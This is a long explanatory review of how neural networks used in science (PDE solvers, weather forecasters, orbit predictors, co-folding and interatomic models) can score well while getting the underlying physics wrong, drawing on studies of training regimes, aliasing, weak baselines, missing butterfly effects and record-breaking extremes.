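| Over-trained | Low | High | Too few points or examples |

Only the over-trained regime is a hidden failure, because the training loss alone can't distinguish it from success. An under-trained network has a high loss. The maps also suggest that the optimisation and overfitting explanations can both be right, in different parts of the range. The boundaries between regimes were sharpest for physics-informed networks and more gradual for Fourier neural operators and neural ordinary differential equations.

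The same three regimes appeared for physics-informed networks on convection, reaction, wave and reaction-diffusion equations. Changing the training method moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove any of them. With ordinary training on the convection equation, the training loss stayed low up to a β of about 25. Hard constraints raised this limit to about 50. Ordinary training treats the residual as a penalty with a fixed weight, so reductions in the other loss terms can offset a larger residual. The hard-constraint method trains in rounds and increases the penalty on any remaining residual after each round.

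Gradual training also reached a β of about 50 and needed less data. At β = 30, it did well with 1,000 collocation points, while the hard-constraint method needed at least 5,000. A more elaborate optimiser roughly halved the test error on some problems that were already trainable, but it was unstable on the hard ones.

The shift from 25 to 50 is only a rough measure of the benefit. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a "low" training loss separately for each map, and it was almost nine times looser for hard constraints than for ordinary training. The hard-constraint runs also had up to 100,000 training steps, compared with 2,000 for ordinary training. But the test-error threshold was stricter for hard constraints, so the improvement is unlikely to be just an artefact. The standard for "well trained" was also low, since it allowed test errors of up to 0.43 on the ordinary convection map.

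### Deceptive sharpness and flatness

Researchers who train image networks often judge a solution by the curvature of the loss around it. They measure curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction. In image networks, curvature usually falls along with the loss and training ends in a wide, flat basin, so many researchers take flatness as a sign of a good solution. Wang and colleagues found that in networks that solve equations, good solutions can be sharply curved and poor ones can be flat.

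In the first case, called *deceptive sharpness*, high curvature accompanies successful training. When a physics-informed network was trained on an easy convection problem, curvature rose sharply while the loss was falling fastest, and the good solution lay in a narrow minimum. The largest eigenvalues, a measure of curvature, exceeded 1,000 and sometimes 10,000 for such networks, compared with about 10 for a standard image network. Across problems, Fourier neural operators also had higher curvature where training had gone well than where it had not.

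In *deceptive flatness*, the loss landscape is flat because training has stalled on a plateau where the loss is still high and the slope gives almost no indication of how to lower it. This happened on reaction-diffusion problems with strong reactions. A developer who chose between two networks by picking the one with the flatter landscape would sometimes pick the one that had failed.

The loss landscape is probably sharp partly because the residual contains derivatives. Adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a solution changes its value by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 1. At β = 30, that changes the residual by up to 30. A small change in the parameters can therefore change the loss a lot. Derivatives can't be the whole explanation, because the landscapes were also sharp for Fourier neural operators trained only on example solutions, whose loss contains no derivatives.

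Wang and colleagues also connected two solutions to the convection equation at β = 40, one from ordinary training and one from hard constraints, by a path through the loss landscape. Judging by the training loss, both appeared to lie in the same basin, consistent with what Xu and colleagues found, but the test errors were very different.

### Neural operators on unfamiliar grids

A Fourier neural operator accepts a grid of any spacing. Its developers claimed that a network trained on coarse simulations, which take less computation, could therefore make accurate predictions on fine grids without further training. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on flow through porous material, the one-dimensional Burgers equation, and turbulent flow.

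Researchers first changed the grid without changing the physical content. They removed the fine detail from porous-flow data, trained a network on a 16 × 16 grid, and tested it on the same kind of smooth data at up to 128 × 128. The predictions contained fine detail that was in neither the training nor the test data. The researchers then kept the grid fixed and varied the amount of fine detail in the data. The networks got the fine detail wrong whether the test data had more or less of it than the training data.

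Much of this is *aliasing*. A grid with r points across can represent waves of up to r/2 cycles. A wave with n cycles, where n is between r/2 and r, has the same values at the grid points as a wave with r − n cycles. For example, on a grid with 16 points across, a wave with 12 cycles can't be distinguished from one with 4.

This can happen inside the network even when the input is smooth. Between its wave-based steps, the network applies a nonlinear function at every grid point, which creates shorter waves. For example, squaring a wave of 6 cycles produces one of 12. On a 16-point grid, the 12-cycle wave appears as 4 cycles, and training fits the later layers to that. A 32-point grid represents all 12 cycles, so the later layers receive a signal that was absent from training. Changing the grid therefore acts as a distribution shift, even though the physical system is the same.

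For turbulent flow, the test loss varied by a factor of ten between resolutions, and the errors built up from one time step to the next. Adding the residual to the loss didn't help, and the network did worse the more weight the residual had. Two designs that filter out the short waves avoided aliasing, but could not predict detail finer than in their training data.

Training on a mixture of resolutions worked much better. Most of the examples could be coarse, which take less computation to produce, with as little as 10% at each of three finer resolutions. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) proves that without finer training data, accuracy at finer resolutions can't be guaranteed in general, even for simple problems, although it is possible when the problem is smooth enough. This makes sense because two fields can agree at every point of a coarse grid and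 differ in between.

Some neural operators also have trouble with moving fronts. DeepONet, a common design, builds its output by adding up p learned shapes. Representing a sharp front that could be anywhere takes many shapes, and the error can't fall faster than about 1/p. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite DeepONet errors of 8.0% and 28.5% on two problems of this type, compared with 0.7% and 1.6% for the Fourier neural operator, which isn't limited to a sum of learned shapes.

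### Weak comparisons with conventional solvers

The main argument for these networks is speed, and many papers report that they are hundreds or thousands of times faster than conventional solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the two on equations related to fluids. They left out physics-informed networks, which were already known to be slower than conventional solvers on such problems.

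McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, 76 of which claimed that the network outperformed a conventional solver. They checked whether each of the 76 made the comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the conventional solver was an efficient one for that equation. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one check, two were doubtful, and 14 passed both.

Speeds should be compared at equal accuracy because a conventional solver can trade accuracy for speed. In a two-dimensional simulation, doubling the grid spacing and the time step cuts the work roughly eightfold. If a network is less accurate than the solver that produced its training data, the fair comparison is with that solver on a coarser grid.

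McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, and the conventional solver did better in seven. In the most cited article, a network reported to be up to 1,000 times faster was only seven times faster than the stronger solver. Another network, reported to be 24 times faster, was ten times slower, and a third, reported to be 80 times faster, was slightly slower.

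They also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Among the 76 articles that claimed a win, 80% mentioned speed or the computation required in the abstract. Only 8% did in a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors would have known their method was slower. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recalls doing something similar when physics-informed networks failed on some simple equations from plasma physics. He presented the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference.

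The review covers only fluids and relies on the reviewers' judgement of which solvers are efficient. But when they were unsure whether an article had followed a rule, they assumed that it had. According to McGreivy, the computational scientist Lorena Barba called the results "solid evidence", and Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google had reached similar conclusions, said they summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, replied that networks might do better on complex industrial problems.

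Huang and colleagues accept the 79% figure without recounting the articles, but they add the cost of training. Suppose a conventional solution costs c, a network's prediction costs s, and the network needs M conventional solutions plus a training cost T. It saves computing only after N uses, where

N > (Mc + T) / (c − s).

However fast a network is, it must be used more times than the number of solutions it was trained on before it saves any computation overall. Huang and colleagues measured this break-even point for porous flow with 1,000 training solutions, and found it was about 30,000 uses on a 64 × 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, so a coarse conventional solver could still match it. In the main application in the original Fourier neural operator paper, the network made each prediction 440 times faster but the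 whole task only about 1.5 times faster.

Newer networks are still less accurate than conventional simulations in some cases. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) lists errors for 16 network configurations after 80 time steps. The lowest was 0.316, while a conventional simulation on a coarse 64 × 64 grid had an error of 0.010.

### Where the networks have done well

Networks have a clear advantage in problems with many dimensions. A grid with ten points along each of 100 dimensions would have 10¹⁰⁰ points, more than any computer could store. Huang and colleagues note that networks have solved some equations in hundreds of dimensions, but the advantage shrinks when the solution has sharp changes or a complicated geometry.

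Some of the gains in speed are also real. The 14 articles that passed both of McGreivy and Hakim's rules tended to report smaller speedups, several of them between two and five times. Neural operators are most useful when someone needs very many similar solutions, for example to optimise a design. *Soliton profiles* (Haight, Roudenko and Wang, 2025) compared methods for finding the shapes of solitary waves in one dimension. Conventional solvers were more accurate and efficient for a single case, but a trained neural operator could solve many cases quickly.

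Physics-informed networks have improved as well. Besides the 64-bit and gradual methods, some researchers from the 2021 study built the equation into a layer of the network, so that its answers have to satisfy the equation. Berkeley Lab, where several of them worked, reports that this gave lower errors and much faster training than the penalty method. Physics-informed networks are also used for inverse problems, such as working out a material's properties from a few measurements. They have had some success there, but it is still disputed whether they do better than conventional methods.

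## Can a network predict well and have the physics wrong?

On most common measures, the best neural networks now beat physics-based models at forecasting weather from a few days to two weeks ahead, and they need far less computing. Developers typically train them on about 40 years of past weather.

A network trained this way may have learned how the atmosphere works, or it may have found another way to produce the same forecasts, and we can't tell which from its forecast score. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference by training networks to predict the past, a task that physics should make practically impossible.

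### Running the weather backwards

A weather network takes the state of the atmosphere at time t, meaning the wind, temperature, humidity and so on at every point of a three-dimensional grid. It outputs the state a fixed time later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. For a longer forecast, the software feeds each output back in as the next input, so ten 24-hour steps make a ten-day forecast. The training data come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

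A network of this design can be trained to step either forward or backward in time, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained another one on the same pairs of states with the input and output swapped. It stepped from x(t) to x(t − Δt), which they call *backcasting*. They trained both networks on data from 1979 to 2018, on a grid with points about 100 km apart, and tested them from one starting date a month in 2020 and 2021.

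Forecasters often score a forecast map by its anomaly correlation. They subtract the normal value for the time of year from both the forecast and the real weather, then correlate what remains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and by convention a forecast counts as skilful while its score stays above 0.6. For the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, the forward network was skilful for 9.1 days and the backward network for 6.5 days into the past.

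It may seem odd that the past is harder to predict than the future, but the real surprise is that backcasting works at all. Heat spreading along a metal rod shows why. A ripple in the temperature with wavenumber k (the shorter the ripple, the larger k) fades by a factor of e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how fast heat spreads. In reverse, the factor becomes e^(+κk²t), so a tiny error ε grows to full size after a time of

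ln(1/ε) / (κk²).

Better precision hardly helps, because the logarithm is only 37 even when the error is as small as the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻¹⁶. The error also swamps shorter ripples much sooner. If it takes an hour to swamp ripples 10 cm long, it takes 36 seconds to swamp ripples 1 cm long.

In Lorenz 63, a chaotic system with three variables, errors grow 16 times faster backwards in time than forwards. Nearby states separate at a rate of 0.91 forwards, but they also contract in another direction at a rate of 14.57, and in reverse this contraction becomes growth. The atmosphere loses energy to friction and mixing at every scale, most strongly at the smallest, so a conventional solver run in reverse fails catastrophically. Skilful backcasting, or predicting earlier states from later ones, therefore seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which processes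 such as mixing do not undo themselves.

Backcasting also worked when the experiment was repeated with PlaSim, a simplified global climate model that uses no observations, and with three network designs, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of ERA5. The gap between forecast and backcast skill was larger in PlaSim. The networks did learn something about the direction of time, since the gap in ERA5 was widest in the tropics, where heating and storms make the air's behaviour least reversible. For high-level winds, forecasts there stayed skilful 1.91 times as long as backcasts, compared with about 1.4 times at middle latitudes.

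### The missing butterfly effect

In everyday use, the "butterfly effect" means that a small disturbance can change the weather weeks later. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which smaller initial errors grow faster. Very small errors affect very small motions, such as gusts and single clouds, which also change fastest. Errors in these motions soon disturb slightly larger ones, and so on up to whole weather systems.

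Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error needs one day to spread from motions of 500 km to motions of 1,000 km, half a day to spread from 250 km to 500 km, a quarter of a day for the scale below, and so on. The error then reaches 1,000 km in 1 + ½ + ¼ + … days, which never exceeds two days, however small the initial error. Ordinary exponential growth has no such limit. If errors double every day whatever their size, each halving of the initial error adds a day of useful forecast.

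The team made 16 copies of each starting state, gave each copy a slightly different random change, and measured how quickly the winds in the copies drifted apart. In PlaSim and in ICON, a forecasting model used by the German weather service, the smallest changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, they grew at the same steady exponential rate regardless of their size, both forwards and backwards. Tobias Selz and George Craig had first reported this for a forecasting network in 2023. The networks behaved much like the physics-based models when the initial changes were larger, so a test using only larger changes would have shown nothing unusual.

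The networks are still chaotic, since small changes grow. They behave like Lorenz 63, which is chaotic but has only one scale of motion and so no butterfly effect in the strict sense.

### A small system with complete data

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues needed a system that they could record completely. They used the two-scale Lorenz 96 model, a standard test case. It has 8 slow variables X, which stand for large-scale weather, and each is coupled to 32 fast variables Y, which stand for small-scale processes. With the usual settings, the equations are

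dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ.

The terms −Xᵢ and −10Yᵢ,ⱼ damp the system. When time runs backward, they change sign and cause growth, which is ten times stronger in the 256 fast variables. These blow up first and cause the slow ones to blow up too.

The team trained 12 networks with the same internal design and the same measure of error. Six predicted forwards in time and six backwards. In each group of six, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all 264, with a time step of 1, 5 or 10 steps of the conventional solver. These time steps represent 36 minutes to 6 hours of weather under the usual conversion.

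The network trained on the coarsest data, which contained only the slow variables at the longest time step, behaved like the weather networks. Its forecasts were accurate, its time-reversed counterpart made skilful backcasts, and neither had a butterfly effect. The network trained on complete data behaved more like the real equations. Small changes grew very rapidly and its counterpart's backcasts blew up, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the coarsest network's. The other networks fell in between, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the good forecasts, the missing butterfly effect and the skilful backcasts to coarse-graining of the training data.

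They also measured how fast very small errors grow in the slow variables. Converted to weather time, the average doubling times are:

| System | Doubling time of small errors |
|---|---|
| The true equations | 3.8 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, shortest step | 3.1 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, shortest step | 27 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, longest step | 30 hours |

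A network that never sees the fast variables can still learn their average effect on the slow ones, and it avoids the rapid error growth that comes with simulating the fast ones. This helps explain why the networks forecast so well from so little data. A 1994 estimate put the record needed for data-driven forecasting at about 10³⁰ years, but that was for a method that searches the past for a day almost identical to today. Networks can forecast from 40 years of data, partly because they learn a smooth rule instead of looking for a match, and partly, on this account, because the coarse version of the atmosphere is easier to predict.

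Backcasting works for a related reason. The strongest dissipation happens at scales that the data leave out, so the data are closer to reversible than the atmosphere is. The network also estimates which earlier state, among the kinds found in the training data, best fits the present one, rather than running an equation backwards. Backcasting doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, and in early trials very long backcasts drifted into unphysical states.

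The experiment is evidence against another explanation, that the networks lack a butterfly effect because their training rewards blurred, average forecasts. All 12 networks were trained with the same measure, which rewards such forecasts, yet small differences still grew rapidly when the data were complete.

Error growth may not explain all of the lost accuracy. At the shortest step, the network given all 264 variables had strictly more information than the network given only eight, yet its errors in the slow variables were nearly seven times larger after a single step. Fitting 264 variables is a harder task, which may account for some of its poor forecasts.

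Ordinary validation would not have revealed much of this. In five of the six pairs, the forward and backward networks had similar errors over one step, and the large differences appeared only when the team repeatedly fed each network its own output.

### The same trade-off in a working weather model

Nobody has a complete record of the real atmosphere, but Pangu-Weather, a leading forecasting network published in 2023, allows a partial test. Its developers trained four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version continuously without altering it.

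As the time step shortened from 24 hours to 1, the skilful lead time fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and something like the butterfly effect appeared. In the 24-hour version, small initial changes grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size. In the 1-hour version, they grew rapidly, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones, much as they do in ICON.

Rounding errors can look the same, since low-precision arithmetic adds small random changes at every step. The team used 32-bit arithmetic throughout and confirmed that identical starting states stayed identical.

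Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this is the true butterfly effect. Some of the growth near the poles came from the 1-hour version becoming unstable, and at the finest scales the spread exceeded what is physically possible. In Lorenz 96, a shorter step did not produce the effect when the fast variables were missing. The 1-hour version also runs 48 times to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour version runs twice, so accumulated ordinary errors could explain part of the lost skill. The result fits the coarse-graining explanation but is weaker evidence for it than the Lorenz experiments are.

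### Features or bugs?

In experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, more realistic behaviour came with worse forecasts, so they ask whether each oddity in a network's physics is a feature or a bug, whereas researchers usually treat missing physics as a defect to repair. Many conventional weather models also leave out some physics. They filter sound waves from their equations because sound takes a lot of computing to simulate and hardly affects the weather. Unlike sound, the small, fast motions that coarse-graining removes do affect the weather.

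They consider coarse-graining useful for forecasting large-scale weather several days ahead, but misleading when someone uses a network to study how errors grow. For example, anyone who relied on these networks to decide whether better instruments were worth buying would wrongly conclude that each improvement in the initial measurements extends the forecast by the same amount, indefinitely. The problem may also affect probabilistic forecasts, which depend on how fast slightly different starting states diverge, and it may be part of why networks predict record-breaking weather poorly.

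Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry most about networks that emulate the climate over decades, because developers often train these on heavily averaged data, sometimes daily means. Adding physics to the design doesn't necessarily help, since NeuralGCM, which combines a network with a conventional solver, also lacks the butterfly effect.

They add that a network isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a conventional model, which has faults of its own. This makes it hard to tell whether a network has learned the right physics of the atmosphere.

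### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Planetary orbits are a much cleaner case, because the law behind them is known exactly for this purpose. Newton's law of gravitation says that two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned this law.

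Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions. Like a language model, it used a fixed vocabulary, so they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999.

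The network outputs positions, so nobody can read a force from it directly. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it a little further to predict forces, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. They reasoned that a network which already represents the masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to learn a simple function of them. The network predicted the remaining forces poorly.

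They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its answers. This method searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. On five different samples of solar systems it found five different laws, among them

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The formula on the left doesn't contain the distance. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

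A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, although the force on it does, so positions alone give little information about how the force depends on that mass. Distance can be calculated from the positions, however, so the lack of information about mass can't explain why the formula leaves distance out.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks learn whatever is enough for the next prediction. For example, when they trained a network to reconstruct an Othello board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the right one.

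### Kepler's route and Newton's route

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Before training, the network has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, just as a language model starts with no information about which words are related. It has to learn from examples how the bins are arranged in space. In the released network, the best linear readout of a planet's coordinate from the learned representations of the bins had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, which is a poor basis for calculating a distance or its square.

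Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler simulated orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. These networks predicted well, but whether they represented a force depended on how much of each orbit's past they received as input.

Two past positions are enough to calculate the next one, but only with the force. For a short time step,

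r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Networks limited to two positions represented the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. Networks that could see 100 positions represented it less well, at about 0.9, but encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse at about 0.998. They had apparently found the method of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

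The networks given more points also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. As in the weather experiments, the more accurate predictor was further from the underlying mechanism. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, though, so a network that uses one has the physics wrong only in a limited sense. The network would fail in some situations where Newton's law still works, such as when a rocket fires its engine or a second star passes by.

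These readouts show that a quantity is present inside a network, but not that the network uses it. They also require a researcher who knows what to look for, so nobody could run this test in a science where the law is unknown.

### Drugs that stay in a ruined pocket

Even without a complete law, researchers can change an input so drastically that basic physics determines how the output should change. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested *co-folding models* this way. These networks predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, that binds to it. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ligand's atoms lie within about 2 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). On one common benchmark, 81% of AlphaFold3's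 predictions were correct, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged parts of the protein help hold it. The researchers made three altered versions of the protein, each with different replacements for all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, and ran four co-folding models on each version. They also ran detailed physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

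| Change to the pocket | Simulated chance that ATP stays bound | Where the four models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket |
| Replace with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | In the pocket, in much the same position |
| Replace with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | In or near the pocket; two models left it entirely inside |
| Replace each with an amino acid of opposite character | 0% | In the pocket |

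Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the simulations suggest that ATP would still bind fairly often. The results for the other two changes can't be explained this way.

CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the tests on MEK1, which was not. Three of the four models placed MEK1's ligand correctly in the normal pocket and kept it in nearly the same position after every change. The fourth did not place the ligand correctly even in the normal pocket.

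They then altered 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. With every type of change, more than half of the ligands AlphaFold3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. This share hardly varied with the model's confidence score, so a user could not have relied on the score to spot the failures.

Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the altered molecule partly out of the pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 barely moved it. But Chai-1 was the only model to expel a sugar after the researchers added just one methyl group. The simulations suggest this was a mistake, since the altered sugar would still bind 81% of the time.

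Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most of these models start by looking up related proteins and known structures. Changing a few amino acids in the pocket hardly affects that search, so the model receives almost the same supporting information and gives almost the same answer. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports that predictions also barely change when mutations should alter the shape of the protein itself.

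A chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will make a tumour resistant to a drug needs the model to respond correctly to a milder version of the changes in these ruined proteins, even though nobody is likely to make most of the proteins themselves.

### Errors that cancel in crystals

A network can also give the right number because its errors cancel. Póta, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that detects such cancellation in networks that model the forces between atoms (*Thermal conductivity predictions with foundation atomistic models*). These networks learn from quantum-mechanical calculations and can run about a thousand times faster than those calculations. Researchers had compared the networks mainly on energy, which determines whether a crystal is stable.

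The benchmark uses thermal conductivity, a measure of how well a material carries heat. In most crystals, atomic vibrations carry the heat, and each vibration contributes an amount K that depends on how much heat it holds, how fast it travels and how long it lasts. The total conductivity κ is essentially the sum of these contributions. Póta and colleagues calculate two errors, one for the total and one for the separate vibrations:

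total error = 2 |κ_network − κ_reference| / (κ_network + κ_reference)

vibration error = 2 Σ |K_network − K_reference| / (κ_network + κ_reference).

Suppose two vibrations really contribute 6 and 4, and a network predicts 4 and 6. Both totals are 10, so the error in the total is zero. The vibration error is 2 × (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.4, which exposes the mistake.

In the version of the study released in 2024, Póta and colleagues tested five networks on 103 crystals, each made of two elements. The network MACE was right about beryllium oxide for the right reasons, with a conductivity within 7% of the reference. For beryllium telluride it got the vibrations visibly wrong, but the errors largely cancelled. For lithium bromide they did not cancel, and the total was wrong by a factor of two. The averages for all five networks were:

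| Network | Stability score (higher is better) | Total error | Vibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB | 0.763 | 1.594 | 1.808 |
| SevenNet | 0.724 | 0.597 | 0.767 |
| MACE | 0.669 | 0.512 | 0.664 |
| CHGNet | 0.613 | 1.695 | 1.717 |
| M3GNet | 0.569 | 1.397 | 1.469 |

Both errors have a maximum of 2. The network with the best stability score had the worst vibration error, close to that maximum.

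Energy scores miss errors in vibrations because vibrations depend on how the energy curves as the atoms move. The Simoncelli Group's *Metric for physics awareness of machine-learning potentials* explains that the benchmark tests the second and third derivatives of the energy. A ripple too small to matter in the energy can change these derivatives a lot, as with the residuals of networks that solve equations.

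These networks date from 2024, and the benchmark has since influenced their successors. Neff (2026) reports in *AI for Materials Needs to Be More Physics-Aware* that groups at Meta and Microsoft use the benchmark and that the Matbench Discovery leaderboard has added it. Neff wrote the report for Columbia University, where the project's leader, Michele Simoncelli, now works. Janosh Riebesell, who runs the leaderboard, said the benchmark revealed large gaps between models that had looked nearly identical on stability. The failures are often repairable. With a small amount of extra training on lithium bromide, the team brought the predicted conductivity into agreement with experiment.

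The benchmark's reference values are themselves calculated, which limits what it can establish. *MLIP Arena*, by Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues, criticises the field's reliance on error scores tied to one method of quantum calculation and proposes a separate set of tests.

### When prediction is enough

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that a model that predicts how strongly a drug binds without giving insight into why is a technical achievement but not necessarily a scientific discovery. Many users don't need a discovery. A shipping company that wants next week's winds doesn't need to know how fast tiny errors grow, and it can judge the network on thousands of past forecasts. Screening can also do without physical insight when a later test catches the mistakes. Riebesell (2025) found that networks for atomic forces are now good enough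 to pick out crystals likely to be stable, using little computation, before more demanding calculations are run.

Co-folding models can be useful in the same way. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with 489 measured structures of ligands bound to one coronavirus protein, none of which had been public when the models were trained. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program. Success didn't depend noticeably on how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data. However, the protein itself was not new to the models, since up to 326 related molecules were already in public databases.

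The same models did worse on questions that depend on more than the ligand's usual position. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop of the protein had swung open to accommodate the ligand, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. In a separate test on three other proteins, its confidence score was worse than the docking program's score at separating molecules that bind from those that don't. A chemist could reasonably use AlphaFold3 to suggest where a known binder sits, but should not take a confident prediction as evidence that a new molecule binds.

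Accurate predictions are not enough when people use a network for a quantity or situation that its tests did not cover, such as the force behind an orbit or the conductivity of a crystal chosen for its energy. The risk is greater if nobody checks the individual answers. Neff points out that networks increasingly propose materials and select which ones robotic laboratories should make.

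## Do weather networks miss events beyond their records?

Weather networks learn from about 40 years of past weather, but forecasts are often most valuable for events that those years did not contain. A physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not a temperature has occurred before, whereas a network has only its training examples and may have to *extrapolate*, or apply what it learned from weaker events to a stronger one.

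Two teams reported in 2025 and early 2026 that weather networks fail to forecast events beyond their records. In October 2026, two other teams reported that newer networks forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based system. The teams disagree partly because they tested different networks, and partly because forecasts of rare events are hard to score fairly.

### Hiding the strongest storms

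In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation by removing storms from the training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early weather network, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. Another received no tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest of five wind-speed classes. Others were missing these cyclones only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. The team then tested every version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

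The version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Its accuracy for global weather was about the same as that of the other versions, so this measure did not reveal the failure. The forecasts were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one region, which suggests that the network could apply what it learned from strong storms elsewhere.

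A real storm gave similar evidence. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). The storm brought about twice as much rain as any in the training data for that region. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's network GraphCast still forecast it eight days ahead. FuXi, a network developed in Shanghai, forecast too little rain.

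Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's success to *translocation*, meaning that it had trained on similar storms in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that it extrapolated from weaker storms. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes more generally that a local record may not be new to a network trained on the whole globe.

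### Thousands of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, moved from single storms to a large sample. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell s and calendar month m, they took the highest temperature in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m of those years.

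Any later value above r(s, m) counts as a heat record. Cold and wind records are defined in the same way. The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many heat records because it covers many cells and lasts for days. Heat records still made up only about 0.09% of all cases on land that year, so they hardly affect an average score.

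The team tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which are *deterministic* networks: each gives a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes. The team compared them with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks did better on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than every network at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

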